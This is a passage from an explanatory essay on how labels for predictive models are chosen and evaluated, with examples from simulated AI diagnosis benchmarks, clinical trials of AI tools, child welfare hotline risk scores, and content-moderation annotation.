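| Deaths among 100 patients of the first type | 60 | 80 |
| Deaths among 100 patients of the second type | 30 | 30 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more people die, and the model's AUROC goes up. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model was working well.

A useful model can fail the same check. Suppose a triage tool flags 100 patients and correctly estimates that 20% of them would die if they had to wait. Prompt care saves 15 of those 20, so only 5% of the flagged patients die, and the tool's estimate looks too high. If the predicted risks had stayed correct for every type of patient after the hospital adopted the tool, the death rates could not have changed, and the tool would have saved nobody.

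### Simulated patients with a known diagnosis

This problem affects diagnosis less, because treatment can't change which disease a patient had on arrival. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

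*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the journal cases are simulated. The doctor or AI system first reads two or three sentences about the patient. It then sends questions and test orders to a second language model, called the gatekeeper, which has the full published case, including the final diagnosis. The gatekeeper gives out only what a clinician could learn from that question or test. A third model grades the final answer from 1 to 5 against the published diagnosis, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

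In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. With MAI-DxO directing it, the same model asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, then confirmed the answer with a blood test.

The published case contains results only for the tests that the original doctors ordered. At first, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when a doctor or AI system asked for any other test. Nori and colleagues found that this answer gave a hint by showing that the original doctors had not ordered the test. It also discouraged reasonable alternatives. They therefore had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case, without disclosing that it had done so.

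This is a form of imputation, but the gatekeeper has access to the right answer, which bail researchers lack. Real tests, however, are sometimes wrong. Suppose a blood test detects a disease in only 70 of every 100 people who have it. A gatekeeper that always reports the most likely result will return a positive for all 100, so anyone who orders this test in the simulation will do better than they would in a hospital.

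Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, both real and invented. They flagged eight as possible problems but decided that none had given away the diagnosis. The review can't show whether the invented results match what the tests would have found, because nobody did those tests on those patients.

The physicians and MAI-DxO used the same gatekeeper, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either score alone. Invented results would distort the comparison only if one side relied on them more. Splitting the scores by how many invented results each diagnosis used would be a simple check.

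In MedR-Bench, another set of simulated cases, the simulator can reply that no relevant test information is available. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, point out that how long a model keeps asking questions depends partly on these replies and the benchmark's rules. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* partly returns to decision labels. Its "ground truth" for each hospital patient includes the diagnosis and the tests, procedures and drugs that doctors chose. A system that reached the right diagnosis with fewer tests would differ from that record, even though it may have done better.

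Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in triage, because none of the patients in the difficult journal cases was healthy or had a harmless condition. The emergency cases in the *Science* study are closer to ordinary practice. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says they come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of US emergency visits. If the expected diagnosis is the one in the hospital record, it may sometimes be a doctor's best guess on the day, and would then share some of the weakness of decision labels.

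The physicians were also generalists, who in practice would refer many of the difficult cases to specialists, and the comparison didn't include specialists. MAI-DxO's lead over generalists is large and would matter most where specialists are scarce. But a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it in time, and a simulation without real patients can't measure whether their health improves.

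### Trials that follow real patients

Some researchers have moved from simulated cases to real emergency patients. A study by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026 and described by Medical Brief, compared second opinions from a language model and from physicians on randomly selected patients. OpenAI's o1 model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. The study tested the model by itself, so it can't show what doctors would have done with the advice.

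Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO. EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. If that comparison is the main measure, the study will again score the system on its agreement with doctors.

A randomized trial at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, measured what happened to patients. Clinical officers at these clinics see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do. Penda's AI Consult tool uses a language model to check their notes and warn them of possible errors. According to ReachMD, the trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and included more than 9,600 patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now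 an old model.

As in the Dane County trial, randomization lets researchers compare the two groups without filling in missing outcomes. Care still changes outcomes, but here researchers want to measure that change.

Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of visits with the AI tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved clinicians' decisions and notes. ReachMD also reports lower antibiotic-related costs.

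A researcher who scored only the decisions would have called the tool a clear success. An earlier study of AI Consult, by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), covered 39,849 visits and had independent physicians rate the care. Such ratings can detect real improvements, but better notes may also make the same care look better to someone who reads only the notes.

The trial was too small to rule out an effect on patients. With about 4,800 patients in each group, the difference in failure rates has a margin of error of roughly 0.6 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from a failure rate 0.4 points lower to one 0.8 points higher. The range is wider still because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Failures were so rare that a trial would need more than 21,000 patients to have a good chance of confirming even a very useful reduction, such as from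 2.0% to 1.5%.

Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and says she would have missed it without the tool. She referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. A baby sent home with that defect might seem well two weeks later, and the visit would then count as a success in a trial like this one.

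## Child welfare calls and the use of expert agreement as a label

Child welfare offers the best case for training a model on human decisions despite their mistakes, because the recorded outcomes are incomplete and much narrower than what the decision-makers care about.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gets more than 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect. A hotline worker either screens a call in, and a social worker is sent to the family, or screens it out, and nobody investigates. The county introduced a risk score for these workers to use, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

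De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain that the score came from county records on matters such as earlier reports, criminal history and public welfare, not from what the caller said. One model predicted whether the child would be placed in foster care or elsewhere outside the home, and another predicted whether someone would call about the child again. The worker saw the highest score for any child in the family, on a scale from 1 to 20. If a placement score was 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen the call out.

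The placement model has selective labels, because the county only learns whether an investigation leads to placement if a worker screens the call in. For types of call that workers almost always screen out, the county may have no outcome data. Reweighting can't help there, just as it couldn't help lenders with types of applicant they never approved.

Placement is also a narrow outcome. Many children at risk can stay at home if the family gets support, and a model that predicts only placement may rank them too low. The county chose placement because it is serious and depends less on any one social worker's views. Investigators also record whether they substantiated the allegation and whether the county offered the family services.

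Workers' decisions could help with both problems. They exist for every call, and they reflect a wider idea of risk than placement does. If nearly every worker would screen out a certain type of call, their agreement may be the only evidence about those calls.

### Copying only the decisions that workers share

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed using decisions as labels where experts agree and outcomes where experts differ. They extended the method in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). New York's predicted judge, by contrast, learned from every decision.

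1. Train a model on old calls to predict whether a worker would screen each one in.
2. Pick out the calls for which the predicted chance is below 5% or above 95%.
3. Drop any call for which the prediction depends on only a few workers.
4. Use the decision as the label for the calls that remain. For all others, use the recorded outcome if there is one.
5. Train the final model on these combined labels.

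The 2018 version used only the confident screen-outs and didn't include step 3.

Suppose that 1,000 calls fall into three types.

| Type of call | Calls | Screened in | Led to placement | Label used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers nearly always screen out | 200 | 4 | 0 | Decision (2% at risk) |
| Workers nearly always screen in | 200 | 194 | 39 | Decision (97% at risk) |
| Workers disagree | 600 | 240 | 48 | Outcome (20% at risk) |

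A model trained only on placement would treat the second and third types as equally risky, because about 20% of the investigations in each led to placement. It would also have only four outcomes for the first type. The combined labels assign a much higher risk to the second type than to the third. This is an improvement if workers know something about risk that placement doesn't capture, but if they share a prejudice against the families in the second type, the model has learned that prejudice. The 360 calls of the third type that workers screened out still have no label, so the method reduces the selective labels problem but doesn't remove it.

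Step 2 works even if the analyst chose a poor type of model. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, workers screened in about 95% of the calls it gave a 95% chance. With 400 such calls in the test data, the margin of error is about 2 points. But calibration holds only on average, so workers might agree completely on nine-tenths of those calls and split evenly on the rest. Some disputed calls would then still get decision labels.

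Experts may also agree for reasons other than knowledge of risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the method could apply to defendants who are ineligible for bail, since every judge would detain them. But judges would have to detain these defendants however likely they were to miss court, so the judges' agreement isn't evidence of that likelihood.

The method also can't capture much of what workers learn from the call itself. If two families have identical records and the decision depends on what the caller said, no model that uses only the records can predict that decision with 95% confidence, so those calls keep their outcome labels.

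### Agreement or one worker's habit

A confident prediction doesn't always mean that workers agree. Hotline staff work different shifts, and the types of calls vary by day and hour. If one night worker handles nearly all the calls of some type and always screens them out, the model will confidently predict a screen-out, although it has learned only one person's habit.

To detect this, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculate how the prediction for a call would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. Let D = 1 if a worker screens the call in. Give each decision by worker h a weight of 1 + ε, and every other decision a weight of 1. Then

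influence of h on call x = (1 / n) · rate at which P(D = 1 | x) changes as ε rises from 0

where n is the number of calls that worker h handled. The researchers approximate this from the slope and curvature of the model's error, which saves them from retraining the model for every worker.

They then apply two main tests. The first ranks workers by the size of their influence on the call and takes the average rank, weighted by influence. This average would be 1 if one worker had all the influence, and 16.5 if the 32 workers in the Allegheny data had equal influence. The researchers require at least 4. The second test requires at least 80% of the influence to push the prediction in the same direction.

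The second test matters most when cases aren't randomly assigned. In one simulation, a single expert saw 95% of the women and rejected them all. The final model's AUROC was 0.80 with the 80% requirement, but 0.60 when the researchers relaxed the requirement almost completely.

### Experts who share a bias

That simulation was one of several in which the researchers simulated the experts and so knew the right answer for every case. They used vital signs from emergency visits. Patients deserved priority if they would be admitted to the hospital, were over 65 or were in severe pain. The outcome label covered only admission, and in the version below it was available only for patients the experts had prioritized. The table gives each model's AUROC for the wider definition of priority.

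| Simulated experts | Outcomes only | Decisions only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess about younger patients without severe pain who need admission | 0.782 | 0.544 | 0.846 |
| Are usually wrong about those patients | 0.780 | 0.432 | 0.843 |
| Half of them reject every woman | 0.776 | 0.669 | 0.801 |
| All of them reject 80% of women | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.796 |
| One sees 95% of women and rejects them all | 0.776 | 0.615 | 0.787 |
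| All of them reject every woman | 0.695 | 0.544 | 0.594 |

The combined model does best in the first five rows. Even a bias that leads every expert to reject 80% of women does little harm, because the method copies only nearly unanimous decisions. When every expert rejects every woman, the method treats their shared prejudice as knowledge, and the combined model does much worse than a model trained on outcomes. The failure is just as clear when no outcomes are missing, with an AUROC of 0.602 for the combined model and 0.795 for the model trained on outcomes alone.

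Experts' decisions alone can't show whether the experts share an insight or a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the combined labels change the rate at which the model selects each group. In the scenario where all the experts rejected every woman, the gap between men's and women's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other biased scenarios. A large shift is a reason to investigate, though it could reflect a real difference in risk that the outcome label had missed.

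The gains in the first five rows depend partly on how the researchers set up the simulation. Their experts knew about age and pain, which the outcome label left out, so there was something useful to learn from them. The method would help less in a field where experts know little that the outcomes don't already show.

### Results from the county's calls

De-Arteaga and colleagues first tested the method on real data using calls about 47,305 children from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a risk score. Adding decision labels made almost no difference to the model's measured accuracy. Few screen-outs were predictable enough to use, and a model trained on placement already gave those calls fairly low scores.

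The extended method, which also uses confident screen-ins, did better. The researchers applied it to 46,544 calls, the first about each child, with over 800 facts available for each call. They focused on the quarter of screened-in calls that each model scored highest. The county can investigate only about 40% of calls, and it screens in many of those because of what the caller says, so the score would mainly affect a smaller group.

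In that quarter, the model trained on decisions found substantially more calls that led to services or a substantiated allegation than the placement model did, but far fewer that led to placement. The combined model did considerably better than the placement model on services and substantiation, and about as well on placement. When the researchers loosened the tests for agreement, more decisions counted as labels, and the model improved on services and substantiation but got worse on placement.

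Adding the decisions barely changed the racial mix. Among the highest-scoring quarter of all calls, 50.0% involved a Black child under the combined model, 48.8% under the placement model, and 51.9% under the model that copied the workers. All three are well above the 40.5% for calls in general, so the combined model kept a disparity that was already there.

These results support the idea that workers' decisions contain information about risk that placement misses. But services and substantiation are decisions too, and the social workers who make them may share the hotline workers' beliefs. The researchers could check these outcomes only for calls that someone had screened in, so they could not test whether workers were right about the calls they all screened out, which was the original reason for the method.

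### When the tool showed the wrong score

For more than a year after the tool's launch, a software fault caused it to display some incorrect scores. The tool often entered zero where a family's records contained something else. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to change whether a worker needed a supervisor's approval. In a study of 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what the workers had done.

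The workers did use the tool. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after they got it, but the rate for calls with a correct placement score of 18 or more rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also overruled the tool when it was wrong. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations in the first group led to services, compared with 15% in the second. Workers screened in 66% of all the calls that the tool flagged for a supervisor's approval, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were worse at spotting mid-range scores that were too high.

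This is good evidence that workers checked the score against other information, but weaker evidence that they can predict better than a working tool. They had an obvious advantage over the faulty tool because they could look up the same county records that the fault had garbled. The "correct" score is also only what the tool should have shown, and it may have been a poor prediction. Bail judges had no such fault to correct, and most of those who overruled an algorithm did worse than it did.

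These workers had also learned to read the records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people hired later may not have the same skill. If a county stops training workers to make decisions without the score, it may lose this protection against errors.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a trial of a similar tool in one of Colorado's largest counties and measured the tool's effects with hospital records. Hospitals record a child's injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family, so these outcomes don't have selective labels.

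In a trial covering 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022, a random draw determined whether workers could see each household's scores. The score predicted a child's removal to foster care within two years with an AUROC of 0.76. Teams of about five workers screened roughly 30% of calls in, and they mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, at 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the data are compatible with anything from 43% fewer admissions to 2% more. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is narrowly significant. The researchers chose the six measures before the trial, but not the way they combined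 them. All six fell, which is reassuring, though one hospital visit can count toward several of them.

When the teams had the score, they didn't investigate more families or investigate high-scoring children more often. But among the children they screened out, the harm index was 0.06 lower with the score than without it. Nobody investigated those families, so the difference, if it wasn't chance, came from better choices about which calls to screen out. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the screened-in children when the teams had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't. An analyst who measured only how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

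Meeting notes suggest how this happened. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The score summarized the family's history, which may have left more time to discuss the new allegation.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. About 70% of the children were screened out. If better choices about whom to screen out lowered that group's harm index by 0.06, the 30% who were screened in must have been at higher risk, by about 0.14, than the screened-in children in the control group. Yet the average for all children fell, so investigations would have had to prevent all of that extra harm and a little more. The true effect may therefore be smaller than the estimate, which has a wide margin of error.

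Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favored the algorithm, such as that leaving out children whom workers chose to investigate would do no harm. Workers who had the score still did slightly better unless investigations were extremely beneficial, but chance could explain the difference. The trial is better evidence that the score helped workers than that workers should overrule it.

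### When more data makes a score worse

The Colorado results would have looked different if the researchers had relied on the agency's own records. Whether an agency hears about a child again depends partly on who is watching the family. Later calls about the same child fell by only 5%, which could easily be chance. Calls from police fell by 12.5% and calls from schools and other educators rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant.

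Many outcome labels have this weakness because they record official decisions. Foster care placement reflects an agency's decision as well as what happened at home, and re-arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving more information to a model trained on such a proxy outcome can make it worse at predicting the outcome people care about. They advise leaving out a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is associated with a higher rate of the proxy but a lower rate of the true outcome, or the reverse. This often happens when a feature has little to do with the true outcome but directly affects the proxy.

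Suppose that 200 people have the same criminal record, and half of them live in an area with many more police.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Commit another offense | 20 | 25 |
| Are re-arrested for it | 12 | 5 |

A model without data on where people live gives everyone the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. If an analyst adds which of the two areas each person lives in, the model rates people in the heavily policed area as riskier. Its AUROC for re-arrest rises to 0.61, but its AUROC for committing another offense falls to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. More arrest records from the same areas would only reinforce the model's wrong ranking.

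Child welfare tools could have the same problem. A family that relies on public services has more contact with officials who might report it, so records of those services could predict placement better than they predict harm. To apply the rule, an analyst needs to know how each feature relates to actual harm, which the agency's records can't show but hospital records can help establish. In Colorado, children with higher risk scores also had more hospital visits linked to maltreatment, so the score was predicting more than the agency's own behavior. But that check covers only the score as a whole, and a particular feature could still be making it worse.

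### Judgments with no later outcome

For some decisions, no later event could show who was right. When a moderator decides whether a post breaks a website's rule against abusive comments, for example, the question is how people should apply the rule. Human judgments are the natural labels for such decisions, but the result depends on what people were asked to judge.

In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan and colleagues showed people photos of clothing, meals and dogs, as well as online comments. Some participants answered factual questions, such as whether a dog looked aggressive. Others saw a rule, such as an apartment building's ban on aggressive dogs, and judged whether the case broke it. The researchers found more violations when they inferred them from the factual answers than when they asked people directly. Models trained on the factual labels were also harsher than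 models trained on people's judgments about the rule.

For example, suppose people say 40 of 100 comments contain an insult, but only 30 break a rule against insulting other users. They may excuse a mild joke between friends even though they agree that it contains an insult. A model that learned to detect insults perfectly would wrongly flag 10 comments. More labels of the same kind wouldn't correct this, and the model would get a perfect score when tested against them.

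A company that wants a model to apply a rule as people would should therefore show its annotators the rule and ask whether each case breaks it. This may mean paying for new labels even when a large set of factual ones already exists. Annotators may still disagree or share a prejudice, and the company can't wait for an outcome to show which label is right. It could have several people judge each case independently and ask those who disagree to explain why before it chooses a label.
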